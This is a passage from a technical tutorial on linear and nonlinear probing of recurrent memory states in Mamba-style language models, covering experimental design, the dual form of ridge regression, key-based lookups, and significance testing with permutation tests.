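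An alternative is to reconstruct the text. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second Mamba model to regenerate passages of 4 to 256 tokens from the memory of a frozen first one. This method works on any content, and it showed that some kinds of content survive much better than others. The reconstructions omitted numbers most often, leaving out 50.8% of them with a 130-million-parameter model and 22.7% with a 1.4-billion-parameter one. But the second model can guess likely words from their context, so a correct word in the reconstruction doesn't prove that the first model's memory held it. Using random professions from a fixed list avoids this problem.

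A profession is also easy to remember. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) tested a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on retrieving items from about 4,000 tokens of text. The model retrieved 56.2% of the numbers but only 4.6% of the long random identifiers. A high score for professions is therefore weak evidence that the same state could hold an account number.

Every profession on the list is a single token. If "architect" took one token and "software engineer" took two, the text after them would start at different positions, and a probe could pick up the answer's length instead of the profession. Names also vary in length, so the researcher pads the opening line so that the fact always ends at the same token position.

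Each profession appears in exactly 750 prompts, 600 for training and 150 for testing. If 30% of the people were teachers, a probe that always predicted "teacher" would score 30% without using any information from the state. Random draws would roughly balance the professions, but exact quotas keep the chance level at 5% whichever profession the probe predicts most often.

No name appears in both the training and test prompts. If Nora Field were an architect in both, a probe could learn to associate her name with the profession and predict "architect" even at a distance where the state no longer held any trace of it.

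The distractor passages need the same separation, even though random assignment ensures that a passage gives no clue to the profession. A probe trained many times on the canal passage can learn weights that ignore that passage's interference, and the probe's test score would then overstate how readable the fact is after unfamiliar text. Excerpts from the same book share names and vocabulary, so the researcher should divide the passages by book, not by excerpt. The passages should also contain none of the 20 professions, or the probe might output whichever one appeared last, as the classifier for Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM did with nouns.

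All eight readings from a prompt go to the same side of the split, because they share a name, a fact and much of their text and so are nearly copies of one another. If the researcher instead shuffled all 120,000 readings from a layer and assigned 80% of them to training, almost every test reading would have at least one of the other seven from its prompt in the training set. The chance of having none there would be about 0.2⁷, or one in 78,000. A probe with 21 million weights could then score well just by matching test readings to training readings from the same prompt. Yarden and colleagues kept all the readings from a prompt together, up to 64 of them, for this reason.

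### What each kind of distractor text tests

The standard behavioural test of long-range memory is the *needle in a haystack*, in which a model must retrieve one fact from long distractor text. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of such tests with different haystacks. The simplest haystack repeats a short block of filler that begins "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Another consists of essays by Paul Graham. Some tests also add competing facts, which have the same form as the needle but a different key. In the hardest version, these facts make up the entire haystack.

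The choice of haystack can reverse the ranking of models. Yang and colleagues trained three recurrent designs at 1.3 billion parameters and asked for a number after about 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Correct through repeated filler | Correct through essays |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0% | 18.6% |
| Mamba-2 | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4% | 92.2% |

DeltaNet handles filler well because the delta rule changes nothing when it writes a pair that the memory already holds. Essays are harder because they keep adding new pairs, and DeltaNet has no gate to clear out old ones. Mamba-2 has a decay gate, but its accuracy fell as the text grew, even with filler, and was only 30.4% at about 8,000 tokens. These scores measure answers, so they depend on both what the state kept and what the final query retrieved.

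If a profession remains decodable through repeated filler, the state can hold it over time while little new content arrives. Remaining decodable through natural prose is stronger evidence, because the model must either write little during irrelevant text or write it where it does not interfere with the fact. Natural prose is also closest to ordinary use, so it is the best choice for the main experiment. Competing facts test whether the memory keeps similar pairs apart. Hatamizadeh and colleagues similarly describe the needle tests as measuring retention, control of interference, storage of high-entropy values and discrimination between keys.

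A single matrix memory cannot keep some competing facts apart, whatever its gates do. *Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three key-value pairs, in which the first key is the sum of the other two. The first pair stores "No" and the later two store "Yes". Looking up the first key returns the sum of the readings for the later two, so a memory that answers "Yes" to both later keys also answers "Yes" to the first. The paper's own model can avoid this conflict with a second state that keeps a weighted history of the first state, so a researcher who probes such a model has to copy both states.

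Filler can be a harder distractor than essays. In *Dual DeltaNet* (2026), a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba-3, the successor to Mamba-2, scored 22.2% with 1,024 tokens of filler and 66.2% with essays of the same length. This may be because repeated tokens add up in the same direction in a memory without the delta rule, or because such a small model, trained on about 5 billion tokens, handles unnatural text badly. A fact that survives essays may not survive filler, so researchers should test both.

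Competing facts also change what a probe's score means. Suppose the distractor text introduces five more people, and all six professions in the prompt are different. A probe that recovered the six professions but not who held which would be right one time in six, or about 17%. That is well above the 5% expected by chance, but it doesn't show that the state links Nora Field to "architect". Even if the state had lost Nora's profession and kept only the five recent ones, a probe could exclude those five, because professions never repeat, and be right one time in fifteen, or about 7%.

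Drawing all six professions independently removes the second problem, because the later ones then give no information about hers. But it makes the first problem worse, because the probe can reach about 27% accuracy by choosing whichever profession occurs most often. The researcher should compare the probe's score with that 27% before concluding that the state keeps the pairs apart.

The researcher also has to define the label that the probe predicts. A linear probe receives no question, so it can't look up a different person in each prompt unless the state marks that person as relevant. The label can be the profession of the first person in the text, or the researcher can put the question at the start of the prompt.

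### Separating position from distance

A fact's position is the number of tokens up to its end. Position and distance add up to the number of tokens the model has read when the researcher copies the state. The researcher therefore cannot vary the distance while holding both the position and the total fixed, and moving a fact within a text of constant length changes both its position and its distance.

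In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) placed the same anchor token at regular intervals in random text, ended the prompt with the anchor, and measured the probability that the model gave to each token that had followed an earlier anchor. Averaging over 5,000 random prompts removed the influence of particular words. Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave higher probabilities to tokens near the beginning, even though these were furthest from the end of the prompt. Fading with distance can't produce that pattern on its own, but the experiment can't determine how much fading there was, because an advantage for early positions may have hidden it.

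A fact's position could matter because a recurrent state starts out empty. A fact in the opening lines enters a nearly empty memory, while one a thousand tokens later has to share the memory with information from earlier text. The earlier text also affects the residual stream, which in turn affects the gates that determine how strongly the layer writes.

Three conditions are enough to separate the main possibilities:

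| Condition | Fact ends at token | Distance | State copied at token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 256 | 320 |
| B | 832 | 256 | 1,088 |
| C | 64 | 1,024 | 1,088 |

If only distance matters, the probe should do equally well in A and B and worse in C. If the total amount of text matters, perhaps because the state has filled up, the probe should do worse in both B and C than in A. A low score only in B would suggest that the model has trouble writing a fact into a state that already holds a lot of other text.

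In the main experiment, the fact always ends at token 64 and only the distance varies, so one pass through the longest prompt supplies all eight readings. The reverse experiment keeps the distance at 256 tokens and puts increasing amounts of prose before the fact, which requires a separate run for each position. The longest prompt in the main experiment has 2,112 tokens, and the model was trained on 4,096-token sequences, so a falling score can't be due to unfamiliar length.

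The reading at distance 0, directly after the profession, is the baseline. If a probe fails there, the layer probably never stored the profession in a linear form, so a low score at 2,048 tokens is not evidence of forgetting. At the other distances, the researcher can insert a paragraph break at the reading point so that every prompt ends on the same token. Otherwise the last update to the memory state differs between prompts and adds noise unrelated to the fact.

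Position and distance are also hard to separate in Hossain and colleagues' reconstructions, because each of their models handles sequences of one fixed length. They report a recency bias, with tokens at the beginning lost up to six times as often as those at the end, but the caption of the corresponding plot describes more errors at later positions. Their second model generates text from left to right, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Because of these problems, their result doesn't reliably show how quickly a state loses information.

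### Asking the question first or last

A prompt can ask about a person before or after the text, which changes how much the model has to store. Suppose the text lists 150 people with their professions. If the question comes last, the model has to keep every entry, which takes about 650 bits for the professions alone, so the prompt tests whether the state can store the whole list. If the question comes first, the model needs to keep only one profession, or about 4.3 bits, and the prompt tests whether it keeps the right one.

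Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, connect this to *set disjointness*, the standard problem of reading two sets, one after the other, and deciding whether they share a member. A program that reads from left to right has to remember all of the first set to check the second against it, so it needs less memory if the shorter set comes first. A question about one person is like a very short set. When Arora and colleagues trained small recurrent models to find the common member of sets with up to 1,024 items, they did better with the shorter set first, and the difference tended to be larger for models with smaller states.

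They also tried repeating the document and the question, so that the model read the question before its second pass through the document. This raised accuracy by 11 points on average over 16 recurrent language models and six tasks. Seeing the question first may not explain the whole gain, because repetition also gives the model a second chance to store each fact.

A low score on question-first prompts may mean that the model failed to recognise which entry the question was about, rather than that the state lost the fact. When Yarden and colleagues put the word "target" directly before the right entry, accuracy on long phone books more than doubled, although the prompt had already named the person. The profession also became easier to decode from the state. The failure was therefore at least partly in selecting what to write to the state, and adding a marker like "target" is an easy way to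 test for this.

For question-last prompts, the researcher has to copy the state before the question begins, because until then the state can't depend on whom the question will be about. A later reading mixes storage with retrieval. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) read the residual stream at the last token of the question, in 10,000 prompts with eight possible answers. This is a good way to find the layers where the answer becomes available, but it doesn't show where the model stored the answer until then.

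The main experiment with Nora Field puts the question last. The prompt contains only one fact to store, but nothing before the question marks it as more important than the text about canal locks. Running the same names and passages with the question first would show how much that order helps the model retain the fact.

### Which numbers to copy

The probe should receive the recurrent state after the layer has processed the current token, not the block's output. A Mamba layer's output contains both a readout from the state and a term computed directly from the current input. At distance 0 the current input is the profession, so a probe on the output could succeed even if the layer had stored nothing.

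The state and the residual stream can also hold different information at the same time. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, compared them in several Mamba models with a *Jacobian lens*, a readout derived from the model's average sensitivity to small changes rather than trained on labels. One prompt asked about the border of the US state where the Space Needle stands. In one layer of Mamba-2, "Seattle" was the top-ranked word in the state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer over the words "its northern border", then came back. The reverse happened in a question about the emerald as a birthstone, where "May" became readable in the residual stream but never entered the top 100 in the state. These are selected examples, but they show that reading one can't replace reading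 the other.

Wang and Reid also compared copying the state just before the current token's update with copying it just after. The results were qualitatively the same except in a typo-correction task, where the last token's update wrote the correction into the state. In the profession study, the choice matters most at distance 0, where a state copied before the update can't contain the profession.

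The short convolution in a Mamba block has its own buffer, which holds the last few inputs. Hossain and colleagues gave their decoder both the buffer and the recurrent state, which makes sense for measuring everything the model carries forward. For a study of the recurrent state, the researcher should save the buffer separately and exclude it from the main probe. At distance 0, the buffer contains the input from the profession token. At 32 tokens, it no longer holds that input, but the buffer in a higher layer can still contain information about the profession if a lower layer has just read that information from its own state.

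Efficient implementations never compute most of the states a researcher might want. Yang and colleagues explain that these implementations split the text into chunks, pass a state from each chunk to the next, and calculate the outputs inside a chunk without computing the state at every token. The simplest solution is to stop the model at each reading point, copy the state and resume. To check the copy, the researcher can multiply it by the layer's query, add the term that bypasses the state, and compare the result with the layer's output. The two would differ if the state came from the wrong token or the matrix was in the wrong orientation.

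Comparisons with the residual stream need similar care. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that the code for Mamba and for GPT-NeoX, the Transformer design behind the Pythia models, exposes different tensors under similar names. A Mamba block returns its own output separately from the residual stream, which does not yet include that output. A researcher who saves only the item called "residual" therefore gets the stream from one block too early. This vector differed from the correct one by 31% of the correct vector's length in the middle of the network, and by more than 90% at either end. In GPT-NeoX, the list of "hidden states" contains the stream before each block, but its last entry comes after a final normalisation step. Neither mistake causes an error message, and both are worst in the last layers, which researchers often make claims about. Jiang avoids them by capturing the stream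 immediately after each block with the same code for every model.

A hybrid model's memory includes both its recurrent states and its attention layers' cache of earlier tokens. Wang and Reid note that even reading the state and the residual stream together is incomplete without that cache. Qiao and colleagues trained small hybrids with alternating attention and recurrent layers, then limited one type of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the recurrent layers hardly affected predictions that depended on distant text, while limiting full attention made them much worse. If a probe fails on the recurrent states of such a model, the fact may still be in the cache. If it succeeds, an attention layer may have just retrieved "architect" and passed it to the recurrent layer above, so the result is not evidence that the state carried the profession across the text.

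## Fitting a linear probe to a very large state

Each copied state gives the probe 1,048,576 numbers, but the researcher has only 12,000 prompts for fitting the probe. With 87 times as many numbers as prompts, a linear probe can reproduce any labels, including random ones.

### Why training accuracy means nothing

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often a linear classifier can do this. Take $p$ points described by $n$ numbers each, and give every point one of two labels, which allows $2^p$ labellings. If the points are in *general position*, meaning that any $n$ or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can reproduce is

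$$C(p,n) = 2\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\binom{p-1}{j}$$

as Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, state the theorem. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation that adds one point at a time. If some boundary that fits the old labels passes through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p,n-1)$ of the old labellings extend in two ways, and

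$$C(p+1,n) = C(p,n) + C(p,n-1)$$

We can check the formula on the four corners of a square from the first example, where the linear probe failed. The probe's constant term acts as a third number that always equals 1, so $n=3$ and the formula gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ of the 16 labellings. The two that the probe cannot fit are the labelling in that example and its reverse.

When $p$ is no larger than $n$, the formula gives $2^p$, so every labelling is separable. At $p=2n$ exactly half are, and beyond that the share falls very quickly if $n$ is large. In the profession study, $p$ is far below $n$. A linear probe can fit all 20 professions because it can assign any chosen scores to 12,000 linearly independent states. It therefore reaches 100% on its training prompts whether the profession labels are real or shuffled.

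Real states may not be in general position, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are then separable. This hardly helps here, because the state is so large. Pastore and colleagues point out that numbers which never change drop out of $n$, but even if a million entries of the state were constant, the remaining 48,576 would still outnumber the prompts. A perfect training score would be informative for the residual stream, which has only 4,096 numbers, because by Orhan's approximation practically no random two-way labelling of 12,000 points is separable in that many dimensions.

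### Ridge regression and its dual form

Since infinitely many sets of weights fit the training prompts, the score on new prompts depends on which set the method picks. Ridge regression prefers small weights. Let $X$ have one row per prompt, containing the state, and let $Y$ have one row per prompt with a 1 in the column of the right profession and 0 elsewhere. Ridge minimises the squared error plus a penalty, $\|XW-Y\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$, and the solution is

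$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where $W$ has one column of weights per profession. The matrix $X^\top X$ has about 1.1 trillion entries, or 4.4 terabytes at 32-bit precision, so nobody would compute it. The *dual form* gives exactly the same weights:

$$W = X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}Y$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ has one row and one column per prompt, so it has 144 million entries and takes up about 0.6 gigabytes. The two forms agree because $(X^\top X+\lambda I)X^\top$ and $X^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)$ both equal $X^\top XX^\top+\lambda X^\top$, and multiplying by the inverses of the two bracketed matrices turns one solution into the other. For a single prompt with the state (3, 4), a target of 1 and $\lambda=5$, the dual form only requires dividing by $25+5$, which gives the weights (3, 4)/30 and a prediction of 25/30, or about 0.83. The first form gives the same answer but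 requires inverting a 2-by-2 matrix.

Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the dot product of two states, and a prediction for a new state requires only its dot products with the training states. A dot product over a whole layer is the sum of the dot products over its 128 heads, so the researcher can load one head at a time without holding all the states in memory.

The ridge penalty shrinks the probe's weights most along directions in which the training states vary least. Along a principal direction where the states have a total squared spread of $\sigma^2$, ridge keeps a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ of the weight it would have without the penalty. With $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma^2=100$, that is 99%. If the direction carries a fact that a gate of 0.99 then decays for 256 tokens, the fact's size falls to 7.6% of its original value, $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.58, and ridge keeps only 37%. A penalty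 that suits recent facts can therefore make the probe miss older ones, and a researcher who reuses it at every distance may mistake this for forgetting.

### Logistic regression and online training

Logistic regression uses the softmax probe described earlier and maximises the probability of the right professions. It suits classification better than ridge, which penalises a score of 2 for the right profession because the target was 1. But logistic regression has no closed-form solution, and on separable data it has no optimal weights, because once the probe classifies every training prompt correctly, doubling the weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow until a penalty or early stopping limits them. For 448 probes, ridge is the more practical default, with logistic regression as a check on a few layers.

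Yarden and colleagues trained logistic probes online, updating them while the language model ran and then discarding the states. Saving up to 64 states from each of 12,000 prompts and 56 layers would have taken as much as 180 terabytes. They kept a changing pool of 128 states per profession, and after every 12 prompts they took 16 training steps on batches of 64 states from it. They used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately, with a learning rate of 0.001 and no penalty on the weights.

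These settings probably make the probes less accurate than they could be. On its first step, Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate. If the numbers in the state were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, these million small changes would shift the scores of a state in the batch by several hundred, but those of an unrelated state by only about 1. One step would then be enough to memorise a batch. The random starting weights also keep adding noise to the predictions, because no penalty pulls them towards zero. These problems can't produce falsely high scores on new prompts, but they may partly explain low ones. A ridge probe on the same states would show how much.

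### Keeping the test prompts out of the fit

Some heads have much larger entries than others and would dominate the dot products, so researchers usually *standardise* the state by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both statistics should come from the training prompts. Means taken over all prompts would leak little because they contain no labels, but avoiding the leak has no drawback. Yarden and colleagues froze both statistics after the first 4,096 captured states. Entries that barely vary need a floor on the divisor, or standardising will inflate their rounding errors.

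The researcher should also choose the penalty using only the training set. One way is to divide the 12,000 training prompts into five parts, again keeping each book's prompts together, and to fit on four parts and score on the fifth, repeating until each part has been scored once. The researcher then fits the final probe on all 12,000 prompts with the penalty that scored best on average, and uses the 3,000 test prompts only to evaluate that probe. Trying many penalties takes little computation in the dual form, because one eigendecomposition of the small matrix works for every value of $\lambda$.

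Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, instead chose the penalty on the same 4,096 queries used for the reported scores, and therefore presents the probe results as descriptive only. The resulting bias can be small. If ten penalties gave ten independent sets of random guesses on the 3,000 test prompts, the best would score about 5.6% on average rather than 5%. Even so, a difference of that size matters when claiming that a probe at a long distance barely beats chance.

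Reducing the number of dimensions can leak far more. Suppose a researcher picks the 1,000 entries that correlate best with a two-way label over all 15,000 prompts, then splits off the test set. Even if the state is pure noise with a million independent entries, the selected entries each correlate with the label at about 0.03 in both the training and test prompts. Adding them up, with signs matching their correlations, gives about 82% accuracy on the test prompts, where chance is 50%.

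Two safer methods don't use the labels. A random projection multiplies every state by the same random matrix. With 4,096 output dimensions, it changes the cosine between two states by only about 0.016. Principal component analysis, fitted on the training states, keeps the directions in which they vary most. After a long passage, though, most of that variation probably comes from the passage rather than the profession. Qiao and colleagues probed the residual stream of a Transformer for one of eight hidden numbers. At the layer where the answer was clearest, logistic regression on the full vectors reached 95.3% accuracy, while principal components followed by a naive Bayes classifier reached 65.5%. The classifier changed too, so the dimensionality reduction may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

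### Why a fixed probe cannot look up a name

Even a perfectly fitted probe has a more basic limitation. Flattening a matrix memory turns each write into a list of all products between an entry of the value and an entry of the key, as *MIRA* (2026) writes out for linear attention. If the probe's weights for profession $c$ are arranged in a matrix $W_c$ of the same shape as the state, the fact adds

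$$v_0^\top W_c\, k_0$$

to the score for that profession. Because $W_c$ is fixed while $k_0$ changes with the name, the score depends on the name as well as on the profession. The model's own lookup, $Sk_0$, avoids this by multiplying the state by the right key each time.

This problem can be serious even in an additive memory that stores two facts. In this example, each value is a single number, +1 for an architect and −1 for a lawyer, and each key has two numbers, so the memory holds two numbers in total.

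| | First person | Second person | State | State times first person's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Nora Field, key (1, 0), lawyer | Omar Reyes, key (0, 1), architect | (−1, 1) | −1, lawyer |
| Prompt 2 | Lena Brandt, key (0, 1), architect | Tomas Hill, key (1, 0), lawyer | (−1, 1) | +1, architect |

The two states are identical, but the first person is a lawyer in one prompt and an architect in the other. No probe, linear or not, can get both right if it receives only the state. Multiplying the state by the first person's key gives the correct answer in both.

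The lookup is exact here because the keys are at right angles. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) gives this as the condition for a lossless readout. If Omar's key were (0.6, 0.8), interference would shrink the results in Prompt 1 to −0.4 for Nora and +0.4 for Omar, but both signs would still be right.

A probe on the flattened state can find a fact only if the keys share a component or the profession is stored in a place that doesn't depend on the name, such as a head that keeps the latest profession under one fixed key. If the keys are only partly shared, the signal is weaker. For example, if the shared part has length 0.3 in a key of length 1, reading along it recovers 30% of the value, or 9% of its power, and every later write with the same component interferes.

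Yarden and colleagues found that putting the word "target" before an entry makes its profession easier to decode. The word may have led the model to store the profession more strongly. It may also have given the keys of all target entries a common component, which would make the same amount of stored information easier for a fixed probe to decode. The probe scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

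### Multiplying the state by the stored key

The remedy is to do the lookup before fitting the probe. The researcher saves the key vector $k_0$ that the layer computed when it wrote the fact, multiplies the later state $S$ by that vector, and fits the probe to the result, $Sk_0$. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) used this method with ridge regression on small mLSTM models, which have a gated matrix memory. The probe decoded about half of the stored pairs, even from models that answered at chance.

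In the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, groups of 16 heads share a key, so each layer needs only eight keys of 128 numbers. The lookup reduces each head's 8,192 numbers to 64, and the whole layer's million to 8,192. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on 8,192 numbers can still separate practically any two-way labelling of 12,000 prompts, so training accuracy remains uninformative for a whole layer, though it is informative for a single head's 64 numbers.

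Aquino-Michaels found that decoding worked only with the key from the value's position, where the short convolution had already mixed the name and the value. In the profession prompt, this is the key computed at "architect", not at "Field". But that key may itself contain the profession. If the states of different prompts are similar, multiplying the key by almost any of them could let a probe read "architect" from the result, even if the layer never stored it. Aquino-Michaels's control doesn't rule this out, because it used the key of a different pair from the same sequence, and that key would carry the wrong value. A better check is to multiply Nora's key by the state from someone else's prompt. If the probe still finds her profession, the information came from the key.

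The researcher also has to save the state or compute the product while the model runs, because the layer's ordinary outputs are not enough. *ReaDy* (2026) proves that the answers to a set of queries determine the answer to a new query only if the new query is a weighted sum of the old ones. A head reads each state with only one query before the next token changes the state, so the head's output almost never determines what Nora's key would have returned.

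Another option is to use the query that the model computes when it is asked about Nora. Larson tried this on a small DeltaNet that recalled 32 new pairs with 99.95% accuracy. Ridge probes on the state multiplied by various queries barely recovered the target vectors. Their best average cosine was 0.167, compared with 0.104 for a probe fitted to shuffled targets and 0.894 for a probe on the model's last hidden vector. Larson rightly does not conclude that the storage is nonlinear. The test was also hard because each readout had only 64 numbers. If the targets were spread evenly over the model's 256 dimensions, no linear map from 64 numbers could average a cosine above 0.5. A fairer test would be to find which of the 32 stored values best fits the readout, because a readout can identify an item without reconstructing its whole vector.

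### Readouts that use no labels

Some readouts avoid the fitting problem because they aren't trained on the professions. The *logit lens* takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This assumes that all layers represent information in the same way as the last one. The method also can't be applied directly to a recurrent state, which has a different shape from the residual stream.

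The *Jacobian lens* translates the state first. For each layer, Wang and Reid compute

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s}\right]$$

where $s$ is the flattened state and $Z$ is the sum of the final-layer residual vectors at the current and later tokens. The matrix $J$ records how a small change in each stored number would change those vectors, averaged over positions in 1,000 ordinary text passages. Multiplying a state by $J$ gives a vector that the model's final step can turn into token scores. One version includes effects that pass through the layer's own later states, while another keeps only the path through the current readout. For a fact that nothing in the canal passage calls for, the version with later states is the more suitable.

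For the 8-billion-parameter model, $J$ would have about 4.3 billion entries per layer, far more than the 21 million weights of the profession probe. But it can't overfit to the profession labels, because it is computed without them. A researcher can score the 20 profession words with the lens, take the highest as the prediction, and compare the accuracy directly with that of a trained probe. High accuracy would suggest that the state stores the profession in a form that tends to make the model output the word. Low accuracy would be weaker evidence that the profession is missing, because a trained probe can find it in forms that have no such average effect.

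The Jacobian lens doesn't solve the lookup problem either, because it is a fixed linear map and the derivative of a readout with respect to the state depends on the current query. Averaging over many passages leaves mostly what the queries have in common, so a profession that only Nora's name can retrieve is likely to disappear from the average.

### What a small nonlinear probe adds

A probe with one hidden layer can separate the corners of the square, and it can sometimes recover a profession without the key. If the state held only Nora's fact, $S=v_0k_0^\top$ with a key of length 1, then

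$$SS^\top = v_0 k_0^\top k_0 v_0^\top = v_0 v_0^\top$$

and the key drops out. A probe that can multiply entries of the state could identify the profession whatever the name, even if the keys had nothing in common. With several facts under keys at right angles, the same product adds up $vv^\top$ for each of them, which reveals the professions in the prompt but not who holds which.

Control tasks with arbitrary labels show that nonlinear probes are better at memorising than linear ones. On the full state, a hidden layer of just 100 units would have about 105 million weights. The extra flexibility also doesn't guarantee a higher score. Qiao and colleagues' small neural network reached 91.2% at the layer where logistic regression reached 95.3%, and 54.9% at the last layer, where logistic regression reached 74.9%. A network of this kind can approximate a linear classifier, so the shortfall probably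 came from fitting it to only 8,000 prompts.

According to Belinkov, some researchers favour the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present, while others want to see accuracy across a range of complexities. For a recurrent state, the linear probe and the key lookup should come first, because the lookup adds only the multiplication the model itself performs and learns no extra weights. If a nonlinear probe then does clearly better on new prompts, the state contains the profession in a form that neither the linear probe nor the lookup can recover.

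## Ruling out chance across many layers and distances

For each layer and distance, the fitted probe gets one score, the share of the 3,000 test prompts for which it picks the right profession. About half of these 448 scores would be above 5% by luck even if none of the states held the profession. Luck matters most at long distances, where the fact fades and the scores fall close to chance.

### The margin of error for one probe

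A probe with no information about the profession gets 150 of the 3,000 test prompts right on average. If it picks all the professions about equally often, the number varies as it would in 3,000 throws of a 20-sided die. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation in the score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{3000}} \approx 0.0040$$

or 0.4 percentage points. Only a score above chance is evidence that the state holds the profession, so the test is one-sided. Luck lifts a score more than 1.645 standard errors above chance 5% of the time, which puts the threshold at about 5.65%, or 170 right answers.

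*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error next to every score. For scores away from chance, the formula uses the score itself instead of the 5% chance rate. A probe that scores 30% has a standard error of 0.84 points, so its 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from 28.4% to 31.6%.

These calculations approximate the exact distribution of right answers with a bell curve. That works well for 3,000 prompts, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. A test of whether the probe can recognise architects has only 150 prompts. For a probe that guesses, the bell curve puts the 5% threshold just below 12 right answers, but the exact probability of 12 or more is 7.4%, so the correct threshold is 13.

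### Many readings from one prompt

In the main design, each probe gets one reading per prompt. A researcher could instead fit one probe per layer to readings from many distances, as Yarden and colleagues did. With 64 readings from each test prompt, there would be 192,000 results, and the formula above would give a standard error of 0.05 points and a threshold of 5.08%.

That threshold is far too low, because readings from the same prompt are so similar. If the probe happens to guess "architect" for Nora Field after 200 tokens, it will probably do so again after 210. If results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 192,000 readings are worth only

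$$\frac{192{,}000}{1 + (64-1)\times 0.5} \approx 5{,}900$$

independent ones. The standard error is then 0.28 points, and a probe with no information would exceed 5.08% about 39% of the time. Taking more readings from each prompt hardly helps. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of readings from 3,000 prompts would be worth only 6,000 independent results.

The researcher doesn't have to guess the correlation. Miller gives a clustered standard error, which comes directly from the results:

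$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if the probe is right on reading $i$ of prompt $c$ and 0 otherwise, $\bar{s}$ is the overall score, and $n$ is the number of readings. The formula sums the deviations within each prompt before squaring the total, so deviations in the same direction accumulate, while unrelated ones mostly cancel. The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34, while the simple formula gave 0.44.

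The average also depends on how many readings each prompt contributes. Yarden and colleagues limited training to 64 states per prompt but evaluated their probes after every profession that followed the target. In a list of 150 people, a target near the top can contribute more than 100 readings and one near the end only a few, so a plain average over readings mostly reflects the early targets. Averaging within each prompt first gives every prompt the same weight.

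Distractor passages from the same book also form clusters, but only when a probe does better than chance. The researcher assigned professions without regard to the book, so the results of a probe at chance are independent within a book. A probe that does better than chance may be less accurate on some books than on others. If the 3,000 passages came from 100 books and the results within each book had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of a 30% score would rise from 0.84 to 1.31 percentage points.

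### The permutation test

A permutation test finds the chance level by experiment. The researcher destroys any link between states and professions and measures how well the same procedure scores without it. For one layer and distance, the steps are:

1. Shuffle the professions among the prompts, separately in the training and test sets, so that each profession keeps its 600 training and 150 test prompts. If a prompt has several readings, they all receive the same new label.
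2. Refit the probe to the shuffled labels, repeating every choice that depended on the labels, including the choice of penalty.
3. Score the new probe on the test prompts with their shuffled labels.
4. Do this $m$ times, and count the number $b$ of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

For example, if the real score is 5.8% and 26 of 999 shuffled scores reach it, p is 27/1,000, or 0.027. This is the probability of scoring at least 5.8% if the states contain no information about the profession.

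The formula adds 1 because, without such information, the real labelling is just another random labelling, equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using $b/m$ instead produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a 5% cut-off, the false positive rate is 9.5%. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. No later correction could remove them, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

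The test is valid for any number of shuffles, but using fewer raises the smallest p-value it can give. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that 20 shuffles are just enough for a single test at the 5% level, since 1/21 is 0.048. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed language models for geographical knowledge and used the average of ten shuffled runs as a baseline. An average helps judge the size of an effect, but it doesn't show how much the shuffled scores vary. Even a full permutation test with ten shuffles could not give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

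Ridge probes make the test practical because, in the dual form, a shuffle changes only the label matrix $Y$. The matrix of dot products between states stays the same, and so does its eigendecomposition. Refitting all 448 probes 10,000 times at a fixed penalty should take minutes on a current GPU, or hours if every refit repeats the choice among ten penalties. A probe trained with Adam has to be retrained from scratch for each shuffle.

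### Choosing what to shuffle

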